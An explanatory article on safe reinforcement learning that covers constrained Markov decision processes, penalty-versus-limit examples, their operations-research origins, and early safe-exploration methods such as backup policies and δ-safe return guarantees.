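# Safe reinforcement learning: its origins, its algorithms and the people who built it

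## What is safe reinforcement learning?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm within limits, during learning, afterward, or both. The agent may be a robot arm, a driving program or the controller of a power grid, and the harm may be a collision, a broken machine or a blackout. The field took much of its mathematics from operations research and control theory. Two works from the late 2010s shaped much of the field as it is today. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to train neural networks under explicit safety limits. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) supplied simulated robot tasks for comparing such methods, and simpler methods did better on those tasks than constrained policy optimization.

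### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* makes decisions, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*. For a robot, the state might include its position, its speed and the locations of nearby obstacles. The agent picks an *action*, such as a force for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that scores what just happened. The standard model of this loop is the *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. One run from start to finish is an *episode*.

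An agent chooses its actions using a rule called its *policy*, written $\pi$. A deterministic policy assigns one fixed action to each state, while a random policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs action probabilities. The network's weights, written $\theta$, determine the agent's behaviour.

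The agent's goal is a high *return*, which is the total reward of an episode or run. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the subject, gives two versions of it. The fixed-length return is a plain sum over $T$ steps, $\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$. The discounted return runs on without end, but each reward shrinks with its distance in the future:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

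where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Discounting also has a purely mathematical use, because an endless sum of rewards may otherwise grow without bound. Since chance enters at every step, what the agent maximises is the *expected return* $J(\pi)$, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce.

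Many of the field's algorithms improve the policy by following a *policy gradient*. OpenAI's *Part 3* introduces this as the gradient of the policy's performance with respect to its parameters, which is to say the direction in which a small change of the weights raises $J$ fastest. In its simplest form it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, R\Big],$$

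with $R$ the return of the episode. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates this average from them, moves the weights a small step in that direction and starts again. Actions that led to high returns become more probable and the others less so.

The safety problem arises from this procedure because the estimate comes only from actions the agent has tried. A robot that starts with no other knowledge has to collide with something to learn that collisions are bad.

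### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "respect safety constraints during the learning and/or deployment processes", or at least to keep the system performing reasonably. The definition is deliberately broad, covering both methods that change the agent's objective and methods that change only how it explores. In a newer survey, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) are stricter and say the constraints should hold during both training and deployment.

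The "and/or" matters in practice. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets. At the start it may flail at random, and it could hit someone working nearby. If after a month it never touches anybody, its final policy is safe even though its training was not. If that training took place in a simulator, nobody got hurt and only the final policy counts. Training usually took place in simulators in 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that some of it would have to move into the real world, because simulators are poor at reproducing things like human behaviour. Conversely, an agent that learns entirely from recorded data does no harm while it learns, but may still end up with a dangerous policy.

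Safety can be measured both in the final policy and during training. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark comparisons use the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues add the *cost rate*, which is the total number of unsafe events during training divided by the number of steps. If two training runs of equal length produce identical policies, but one had 200 collisions and the other 20,000, then of these measures, only the cost rate will differ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between theoretical guarantees, sorting algorithms by whether their proofs of safety apply during training or only after convergence, once the policy has settled. A guarantee that applies only after convergence puts no limit on the number of accidents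 before then.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Most current work expresses safety through the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It adds to the ordinary decision process one or more *costs*, signals separate from the reward that record unsafe events. In Safety Gym's benchmark tasks the cost is 1 on every step where the robot does something unsafe, such as knocking into a fragile object, and 0 on every other step. The designer sets a *cost limit* $d$, the highest expected total cost that is acceptable. In the discounted form that Achiam and colleagues use, the problem for a single cost is

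$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and its own limit. A policy that stays within every limit is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Linear programming finds this policy exactly when the environment is small and the designer knows its probabilities. The problem is harder in large environments, where the agent has to estimate both $J$ and $J_C$ from experience.

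Ray and colleagues use the fixed-length form, with plain sums over an episode:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The choice between the two looks like bookkeeping, but it changes what $d$ means. In the fixed-length form, with a cost of 0 or 1 per step, a limit of 25 means 25 unsafe steps per episode on average, and anybody can check that. In the discounted form with $\gamma = 0.99$, an unsafe step at the very start counts as 1 and an unsafe step at time 500 counts as less than 0.007. A robot could meet a fairly strict discounted limit and still run into things late in every episode. (Practice is messier than either formula. OpenAI notes that programmers often aim at the undiscounted return while using a discount factor inside their estimates.)

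Keeping the cost separate from the reward lets the designer limit the cost directly. If the designer instead subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, the agent might still do best by behaving unsafely. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, the car earns the most by driving recklessly, even after the fines. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

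Ray and colleagues make two complaints about the fixed penalty. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not account for safety during training. They hold that constraints resolve both problems, but they qualify the second claim by noting that a CMDP only defines which policies are acceptable and leaves it to the algorithm to stay among them while learning.

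### A robot with two routes

A small example shows the difference between a limit and a penalty. In each episode a robot takes one of two routes. The fast route brings a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 5. The slow route brings a reward of 4 and no cost. The cost limit is 1.

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot goes fast. Then

$$J = 10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p, \qquad J_C = 5p .$$

The reward rises with $p$, so the best feasible policy sets $p$ as high as the limit permits, where $5p = 1$ and $p = 0.2$. The robot takes the fast route 20% of the time and earns 5.2 on average.

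Now drop the limit and charge a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The score becomes

$$4 + 6p - 5\lambda p = 4 + (6 - 5\lambda)\,p .$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its maximum is at one end or the other. If $\lambda$ is below 1.2, the line slopes upward and the robot always goes fast, at five times the permitted cost. If $\lambda$ is above 1.2, the robot always goes slow and earns 4, which is 1.2 less than it could earn within the limit. At exactly 1.2 the line is flat and every $p$ from 0 to 1 scores 4, so 0.2 scores no better than 0.9. Tuning the penalty is therefore not enough to find the right mixture.

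Penalties can work in some cases. If we add a middle route with reward 7 and cost 1, any penalty between 0.75 and 3 makes it the best choice, and it is also the best feasible policy. But the designer would need to know the rewards and costs of all three routes to work out that range, and people use agents that learn by trial and error precisely because they don't have this information.

In the two-route problem, the value 1.2 is the price of safety at the solution, measured in reward per unit of cost. If the cost limit rises from 1 to 2, the robot can go fast 40% of the time, and its reward rises by 1.2 to 6.4. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the *Lagrange multiplier*, the adjustable penalty in many of the field's algorithms, as a price in this sense.

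The solution is also random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Here the only deterministic policy within the limit is to go slow every time, and reaching 5.2 requires choosing between the two routes at random, with unequal probabilities. Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomised solutions with having several constraints, but this example shows that one constraint is enough.

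### Averages, bad episodes and single steps

A limit on expected cost allows single episodes to exceed it, as long as the average does not. If the robot's fast route has a cost of exactly 5 every time, one episode in five goes well over the limit, and the other four bring the average back down. Whether the robot is safe then depends on what the cost measures. Such a limit may be just what the designer wants for wear on a gearbox, but it probably is not for injuries.

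Stricter limits exist, and they give different answers for the same two routes:

| Limit | Largest share of fast trips | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | 20% | 5.2 |
| Total cost above 1 in at most 10% of episodes | 10% | 4.6 |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes at most 1 | 2% | 4.12 |
| Total cost at most 1 in every episode | 0% | 4 |
| No cost at any step | 0% | 4 |

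The limit on how often episodes go wrong is called a *chance constraint*. It is awkward to optimise directly, so a common approach, described by Wachi and colleagues, is to limit the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states instead. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than this number, so keeping the number at or below 0.01 keeps the chance of an accident at or below 1%. This substitute can be much too strict. A robot that enters a danger zone in 1% of episodes and needs 50 steps to get out meets the original 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is 50 times the substitute limit.

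The average over the worst episodes is the *conditional value at risk*, a measure also used in finance. It depends on both how bad the bad cases are and how often they occur. A stricter criterion considers only the single worst outcome. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$, while a second has $310 + 2\gamma$ for both. Maximising the expected return selects the first policy, which is only one point better on average. Maximising the worst case selects the second, which seems right here, but the same rule can make an agent extremely pessimistic because it gives full weight to disasters that almost never happen.

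A *state-wise constraint* applies in every state or at every step, with no averaging over the episode. Kushwaha and colleagues list cases that call for one, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the distance to the car in front and the dose of a drug. Exceeding the bound even once can do damage that later good behaviour cannot repair. Some formulations average over the random choice of action at each step, while others require the bound to hold with certainty. Wachi and colleagues observe that requiring certainty usually reduces reward somewhat. They also show how to convert a cap on the total that must hold in every episode into a cap on each step. The agent keeps track of its remaining allowance, and the cap on each step tightens as the allowance runs down. If an episode may contain three contacts and two have happened, at most one more is permissible at the next step.

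The right algorithm depends largely on which kind of limit the designer chooses. Lagrangian methods take a limit on expected cost and adjust the penalty while the policy learns. Constrained Policy Optimization and its relatives handle the same kind of limit by solving a small constrained problem at every update, within a *trust region*. This is the set of new policies close enough to the current one that data collected with the current policy remain informative. *Safety filters*, many of them from control theory, handle state-wise constraints by checking each proposed action and replacing it if it looks unsafe. Other methods reduce the number of dangerous trials by letting the agent practise in a learned model of the environment or learn from recorded data.

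## Where did the mathematics of constrained decisions come from?

The constrained Markov decision process comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like warehouses, repair shops and telephone networks. Researchers had worked out much of the theory by 1999, when Eitan Altman published the book on it that papers on safe reinforcement learning usually cite. These researchers assumed that the decision-maker already knew the probability of each outcome, so they could compute the best policy instead of learning it.

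### Decisions as a linear programme

In the 1950s, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, instead used linear programming, with unknowns $x_{ij}$ for the joint probability that the system is in state $i$ and the decision-maker chooses option $j$. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), illustrates the method with inventory control, where the state might be the stock on the shelf and the decision the size of the next order. Manne worked with long-run averages. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, credits d'Epenoux with the 1960 version for discounted rewards.

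A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to equations and inequalities that are also weighted sums. Expected return takes this form if we describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less. The return is then $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$.

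Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can't act in a state more often than it arrives there. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s|s',a')$ the probability of moving to $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$. With $K$ kinds of cost, the full programme is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s, \\
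& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c_k(s,a) \le d_k \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K .
\end{aligned}
$$

The equations in the second line are the *flow-balance* equations. On the left are the discounted visits to $s$, and on the right are the starts in $s$ plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Any non-negative $x$ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy, which we get by dividing:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')} .$$

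In a state that the agent never visits, the denominator is zero and any action will do.

(There is a trap in the scaling. Kushwaha and colleagues multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to 1. The limits $d_k$ should then shrink by the same factor, but the survey leaves them as they were. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that would permit 100 times the intended cost.)

### A machine that wears out

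Cyrus Derman, who worked at Columbia University and the Technion, studied problems of this kind in the early 1960s. In *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, Derman (1962) used linear programming to find optimal rules for several of them. Derman (1963) added limits in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*. In that problem, somebody inspects a system periodically and decides whether to maintain or replace it. The aim is to maximize the expected time between replacements, with a cap on the probability that replacement comes through certain undesirable states.

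A much smaller problem of the same sort can be solved by hand. A machine is either good or worn. A good machine runs for a day, earns 1 and is worn the next day. The operator can run a worn machine for another day, which also earns 1 and leaves it worn, or replace it, which earns nothing that day and provides a good machine the next. Each day of running a worn machine has a cost of 1. The machine starts good, the cost limit is 0.4, and the discount factor is 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the numbers short.

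Let $g$ be the discounted number of days running a good machine, $u$ the days running a worn one and $v$ the days spent on replacement. The flow-balance equations are

$$g = 1 + 0.5v, \qquad u + v = 0.5\,(g + u),$$

and solving them for $u$ gives $u = 1 - 1.5v$. The return is $g + u = 2 - v$ and the cost is $u$, so more replacement lowers both. To get the cost down to 0.4, the operator needs $v = 0.4$, and any more replacement than that wastes reward.

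| Policy for a worn machine | $g$ | $u$ | $v$ | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Best within the limit | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Always replace | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

To read off the best policy, divide: $u/(u+v) = 0.4/0.8$. The operator tosses a fair coin every day that the machine is worn.

### How many coins does a policy need?

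The coin is there for the same reason as in the two-route robot example. The linear programme also shows how much randomness is enough.

If a linear programme of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of equations and limits. Suppose there are no cost limits and the agent visits every state. There is one flow-balance equation per state, and each state needs at least one positive unknown because the agent must do something there. So each state has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note in the same journal issue as Manne's article, uses the properties of linear programmes in this way to show that a deterministic optimum exists. Each cost limit allows one more positive unknown, and so one extra action in one state. The machine has two flow-balance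 equations and one limit, and all three of its unknowns are positive.

Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved that for long-run averages, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states when there are $K$ constraints. His proof covers finite problems in which every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends the result to infinitely many states, and *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) gives a matching bound for discounted returns. So an agent with a million states and two cost limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most two of those states.

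Someone responsible for safety may not want to leave even one decision to chance. For long-run averages with a single constraint, Ross showed that a round-robin rule, which alternates between actions instead of choosing randomly, does equally well. However, the choice then depends on more than the current state.

### Finding the policy with a price

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, reached the single-constraint result by another method, which is close to what many safe reinforcement learning algorithms do today. They subtracted the cost, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, from the reward at every step and solved the resulting unconstrained problem by dynamic programming. They proved that the cost of the best policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so they could raise $\lambda$ until the cost fell to the limit.

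Sometimes the cost equals the limit exactly, and then a deterministic policy is optimal. Otherwise, the cost jumps past the limit at some critical $\lambda$, where two deterministic policies tie, one with a cost above the limit and the other with a cost below it. Choosing between them with a biased coin at every step can bring the cost to the limit. In the machine example, the tie occurs at $\lambda = 2/3$. In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross reported that the policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

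The bias of the coin is easy to get wrong. The best occupancy measure for the machine is 40% of "never replace" plus 60% of "always replace", as one can check from the table. An operator could toss a 40/60 coin once, at the start, and stick with the result, which gives the right return and cost on average. But tossing the same coin every day gives a cost of only about 0.31, which leaves some of the allowance unused. The correct daily coin is 50/50. Beutler and Ross warn of the same mistake for long-run averages. The two correct schemes have the same expected cost but distribute harm very differently. With a single toss, 40% of machines run worn forever and the rest never do.

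Their main proof also requires some slack, meaning that at least one policy must meet the limit with room to spare. If the best any policy can do is meet the limit exactly, sometimes no finite multiplier works. A limit of zero on a cost that is never negative leaves no slack, and zero is the limit a designer would naturally set for an accident that must never happen.

### When the process can get stuck

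Discounted problems always have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Long-run averages are harder if the process can settle into one of several groups of states and never leave. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for this case. Kallenberg and his thesis advisor Arie Hordijk later showed that the optimal policy may have to change over time. Their algorithm for computing such a policy needs so many calculations that Kallenberg calls it unattractive for practical problems.

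Bellman's principle of optimality is that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from wherever the plan has led. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that with limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. Suppose that chance sends a robot to one of two factories, where it stays for good, and that the limit applies to the average over both. The best policy may be careful in factory A and reckless in factory B, because the low risk in A offsets the high risk in B. If the robot had started in B, the same policy would break the limit. Limiting each realised run instead of the expectation removes the problem.

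### Broken machines and delayed calls

Constrained Markov decision processes were studied decades before 1999, when Kushwaha and colleagues say Altman introduced them. Derman and Veinott had the idea in the title of a 1972 paper, and Kallenberg treats a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook as the starting point for the subject. Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of problems in which one controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few lost messages and high throughput. Its examples come from engineering, and communication networks show why constraints are useful. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that telephony, data and cable television used to have separate networks, while newer networks carry voice, video and data together. Each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay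 and loss, which makes it much more complicated to decide whether to admit another call.

Those costs measure quality of service, such as smooth video, rather than safety. The use of costs to represent safety is older. Derman's 1963 article, which bounds the probability of failure, is a strong candidate for the first example. Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, kept the probability of a failure in service below a bound. He found that for equipment that ages, the best rule is a *randomised control limit*. Roughly, the operator replaces the equipment when its wear passes a threshold, and chooses at random whether to replace it when its wear is exactly at the threshold. Beutler and Ross mention both kinds of limit, listing "absolute limits on the prevalence of system crashes" next to average throughput.

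These researchers also argued against fixed penalties on the grounds that nobody knows what the penalty should be, as Ray and colleagues later did in 2019. *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems* starts from a system whose operating costs are undefined, except that a failure costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement. In *Approximations for Markov Decision Problems with Constraints*, Hübner (1984) observes that inventory managers have trouble putting a price on undelivered orders and prefer a limit on the expected shortage.

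However, *Probability Bounds* weakens the case for constraints. Its solution is deterministic, and a sensitivity analysis gives a range of failure costs for which an ordinary cost-minimising problem has the same solution. The two approaches are therefore essentially equivalent, and a rough estimate of the failure cost would have been enough. This equivalence does not carry over to Kolesar's problem when the best rule must randomise, as it did for the robot with two routes. The difference seems to arise because *Probability Bounds* limits the average hazard over the rest of the cycle at every point where the operator leaves the system running, whereas Kolesar limits a single overall probability.

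All of this concerned machines with known failure rates. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) as early work that constrained the probability of failure for agents that learn.

### What the theory left to learning

The linear programme has one unknown for each state-action pair. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each give ten billion states, and a robot whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a substantial literature covers constrained problems in tabular and linear forms, and that work on deep networks for large, continuous problems is relatively new.

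Replacing the table with a neural network makes the number of unknowns manageable, but the problem is no longer linear. Return and cost are linear in $x$ but depend on the network's weights $\theta$ in complicated ways, and changing one weight can alter the agent's behaviour in every state. The guarantee of finding the best feasible policy and the count of coin tosses are both lost.

The other thing missing is $P$, the transition probabilities in the flow-balance equations for every state. Control theorists did some work in the 1990s on constrained problems with unknown probabilities, but the linear programme requires them to be known. An agent that doesn't know them has to learn by trial and error, which includes having accidents.

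## How did safe exploration become a research problem?

The first researchers to write about risk in reinforcement learning mostly worried that a policy with a high average return could still do terribly in some episodes through bad luck. They looked for ways to score policies that accounted for this. Research on avoiding accidents while the agent is still learning came later and required different methods.

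### Penalising variance

In 1972, Howard and Matheson proposed a score based on exponential utility, a standard way to describe a decision-maker who dislikes gambling. With $R$ the return and $\beta$ a number that the designer picks, the agent maximises

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

where the approximation holds for small $\beta$. A negative $\beta$ makes variance count against a policy. Suppose that a policy returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so that its mean is 5 and its variance 25. With $\beta = -0.1$ it scores 3.80, and the agent would rather have a certain 4. With $\beta = -0.5$ it scores only 1.37. (The survey by García and Fernández at one point calls a positive $\beta$ risk-averse, but with rewards the formula works the other way.)

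This score is awkward to learn from experience. Mihatsch and Neuneier wrote in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002) that it had no obvious *model-free* algorithm, meaning one that learns from trials without first estimating the transition probabilities. Borkar derived one around the same time, but most work on exponential utility continued to assume known probabilities.

### Planning for the worst

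Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the expected value can be a treacherous guide and proposed judging each policy by its worst possible outcome. His algorithm modifies *Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$. Each entry estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, ordinary Q-learning moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new evidence:

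$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

Heger's version, written for rewards, keeps whichever is lower, the old value or the new evidence:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big(\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\big).$$

The entries have to start high, since they can only fall. If an action ends the episode with a reward of 10 on 999 tries out of 1,000 and −100 on the other, ordinary Q-learning with a small $\alpha$ settles near the average of 9.89. Under Heger's rule, the entry drops to −100 the first time the bad outcome occurs and stays there. In Heger's two-policy example, the rule therefore picks the policy with the better worst case.

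Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 in a grid world with a cliff, where chance affects the agent's moves. The agent became so pessimistic that it never reached the goal, and García and Fernández report the verdict that such pessimism can be "more injurious than beneficial". Gaskett's own compromise replaced the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with a weighted average of the best and worst next actions:

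$$r + \gamma\big[(1-w)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + w \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The minimum is taken over the agent's own actions, so the agent plans as if it might later choose the worst available action. With $w = 0.5$ it was about as pessimistic as Heger's agent, though it did sometimes reach the goal. Heger had also suggested a milder criterion, which ignores bad outcomes whose probability falls below a chosen threshold. Later algorithms used conditional value at risk instead.

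### Error states

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, thought that variance and the worst case were both the wrong measures of risk. They considered a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and it seemed inappropriate to them to express an explosion in the same units when human lives are at stake. In their test problem, a policy that headed for disaster as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal, and the worst case was the same for every policy.

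They therefore defined a set of *error states*, which end the episode, and called the probability of reaching one the *risk* $\rho$. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 for ending in an error state and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost of an episode equals the risk. The problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process in which the agent maximises the value $V$ while keeping $\rho$ at or below a threshold $\omega$.

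Their algorithm learns both quantities by a form of Q-learning and maximises $\xi V - \rho$. It begins with $\xi = 0$, so that only risk matters. If even the resulting policy is too risky, the limit probably can't be met. Otherwise the algorithm raises $\xi$ in small steps until the risk exceeds $\omega$. When value and risk use the same discount factor, this is equivalent to a penalty of $1/\xi$ for each error, which starts out very large and shrinks as $\xi$ rises. Beutler and Ross had worked in the opposite direction, raising the penalty until the cost fell far enough. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, for efficiency and predictability, although a randomised policy can sometimes earn more reward.

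The test problem was a 6-by-6 grid with error states along two edges and two goals, one of them next to the error states. Moves went astray 21% of the time, and the limit on risk was 13%. The policy with the least risk had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value averaged 0.460 but exceeded the risk limit from two starting squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with an intermediate policy that stayed within the limit from every starting square. They then applied the method to a simulated tank feeding a distillation column, where the controller had to keep the outflow steady while holding the tank's level and concentrations within their permitted ranges. Unlike an earlier method for the tank, theirs did not require linear dynamics or normally distributed inflows.

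But García and Fernández point out that the agent learns the risk by repeatedly visiting error states, such as an explosion at the plant. That is acceptable in a simulator, but it makes the method useless if the agent has to learn on the plant itself.

### Learning without wrecking the turbine

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues had this problem at Siemens, where they wanted to use reinforcement learning on industrial plants. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), they called a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold $\tau$. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. It is *critical* if escape is still possible but some available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state, and *safe* in all other cases. These labels follow from the reward threshold and the dynamics of the plant, although Ray and colleagues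 later described the scheme as one in which humans label states as safe or unsafe.

Their simulated gas turbine shows why an agent can't rely on the immediate reward to warn it of danger. More fuel produces more power, but it also causes a humming in the combustion chamber that can destroy the machine. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level, and the agent can change the fuel by only 0.05. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.2, nearly three times what the best policy earns on average. But the turbine's destruction is already unavoidable, because the humming will cross the fatal limit on the sixth step even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step.

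The method has two main parts:

- A *backup policy* leads the plant from a critical state back to a known safe area. Many plants already have a cautious controller that can do this job. Otherwise the agent learns one from recorded data by maximising the lowest reward still to come, instead of the sum of rewards.
- A *safety function* estimates, for each action, the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the backup policy.

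The agent explores outward from a safe starting point. It tries every action that looks safe in the states it knows before it moves on to the next ring of states.

Hans and colleagues wrote the backup policy by hand in one experiment, and in another the agent learned it from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. Neither experiment had a fatal transition. The learned backup policy was worse, so the agent rejected some actions unnecessarily and explored less. Policies trained on the collected data still earned between 1.132 and 1.166 on average, against an optimum of 1.166. The result is strong, but the problem was small, with two state variables and no randomness, and they had not yet tried the method on a real plant.

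### Teachers and helicopters

The backup policy is a form of outside knowledge, and García and Fernández argue that an agent in a high-risk environment needs such knowledge.

Helicopter control was a popular test because random actions crash the aircraft almost immediately. Abbeel and Ng had a teacher fly first. Their program used the recorded flights to learn a model of how the helicopter moves, found a good policy within that model, and tried the policy on the real helicopter. The program could end up flying better than the teacher, but the demonstrations didn't show what to do in situations the teacher never encountered. Martín H. and Lope won the helicopter event at the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition by starting an evolutionary search from neural networks that copied error-free teachers and allowing only slight changes to them. The competition scored performance after learning,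 so their win is only indirect evidence about crashes during learning.

Another option is to keep the teacher available during learning. In Clouse's 1997 method, the agent asked for advice when its estimated values for all actions were close together, which he took as a sign of uncertainty. This doesn't work well in a maze, where most moves really are about equally good. García and Fernández had their agent ask when its current state was too far from any state it already knew. A fixed distance could trigger the request too late, so in 2013 they made the probability of following the teacher rise gradually with distance. In other systems, the human decided when to step in. Vidal and colleagues gave the teacher a joystick with a button that punished the robot and took over control, which works only while somebody is watching.

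### Can the agent get back?

Most theory on exploration avoided the issue by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. The agent can then recover from any mistake, so it can safely explore states it hasn't visited. The assumption fails for a helicopter, because no policy can get it flying again after a crash.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned the assumption into a requirement. The agent has a belief $b$ about which transition probabilities $P$ are true. Suppose that somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $s_T$. Its exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

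$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\big[\Pr(\text{reach the start from } s_T \mid P, \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta ,$$

where the average also covers the random path up to the recall. With $\delta = 0.98$, the agent must have at least a 98% chance of getting home.

They explain why simpler definitions fail. A list of safe states isn't enough, because a state may be safe to visit once but dangerous to visit repeatedly. Nor is it enough for a way back to exist in every world the agent considers possible, if the agent doesn't know which way is right. And averaging the possible worlds into a single model can hide the danger completely. Suppose a ramp is the only way home, and it is either always passable or never passable, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get back. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck for good.

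Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that they could check efficiently, which subtracts a correction wherever the agent is uncertain about a move. If a move either always works or never works, and $p$ is the probability that it works, the correction is $2p(1-p)$. On the ramp, where $p = 0.5$, the correction is 0.5, and the method puts the agent's chance of returning at zero. They found that the correction was twice as large as it needed to be.

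The agent first solves an ordinary decision process to find the best way home from each state. It then solves a constrained one, which maximises a bonus for seeing new things while keeping the estimated chance of return at or above $\delta$. They solved the constrained problem as a linear programme over occupancy measures, citing Altman, and so applied earlier operations research to an agent that was still learning. The solution is usually random, which made the agent wander, so they had it take the safest of the actions that the solution proposed.

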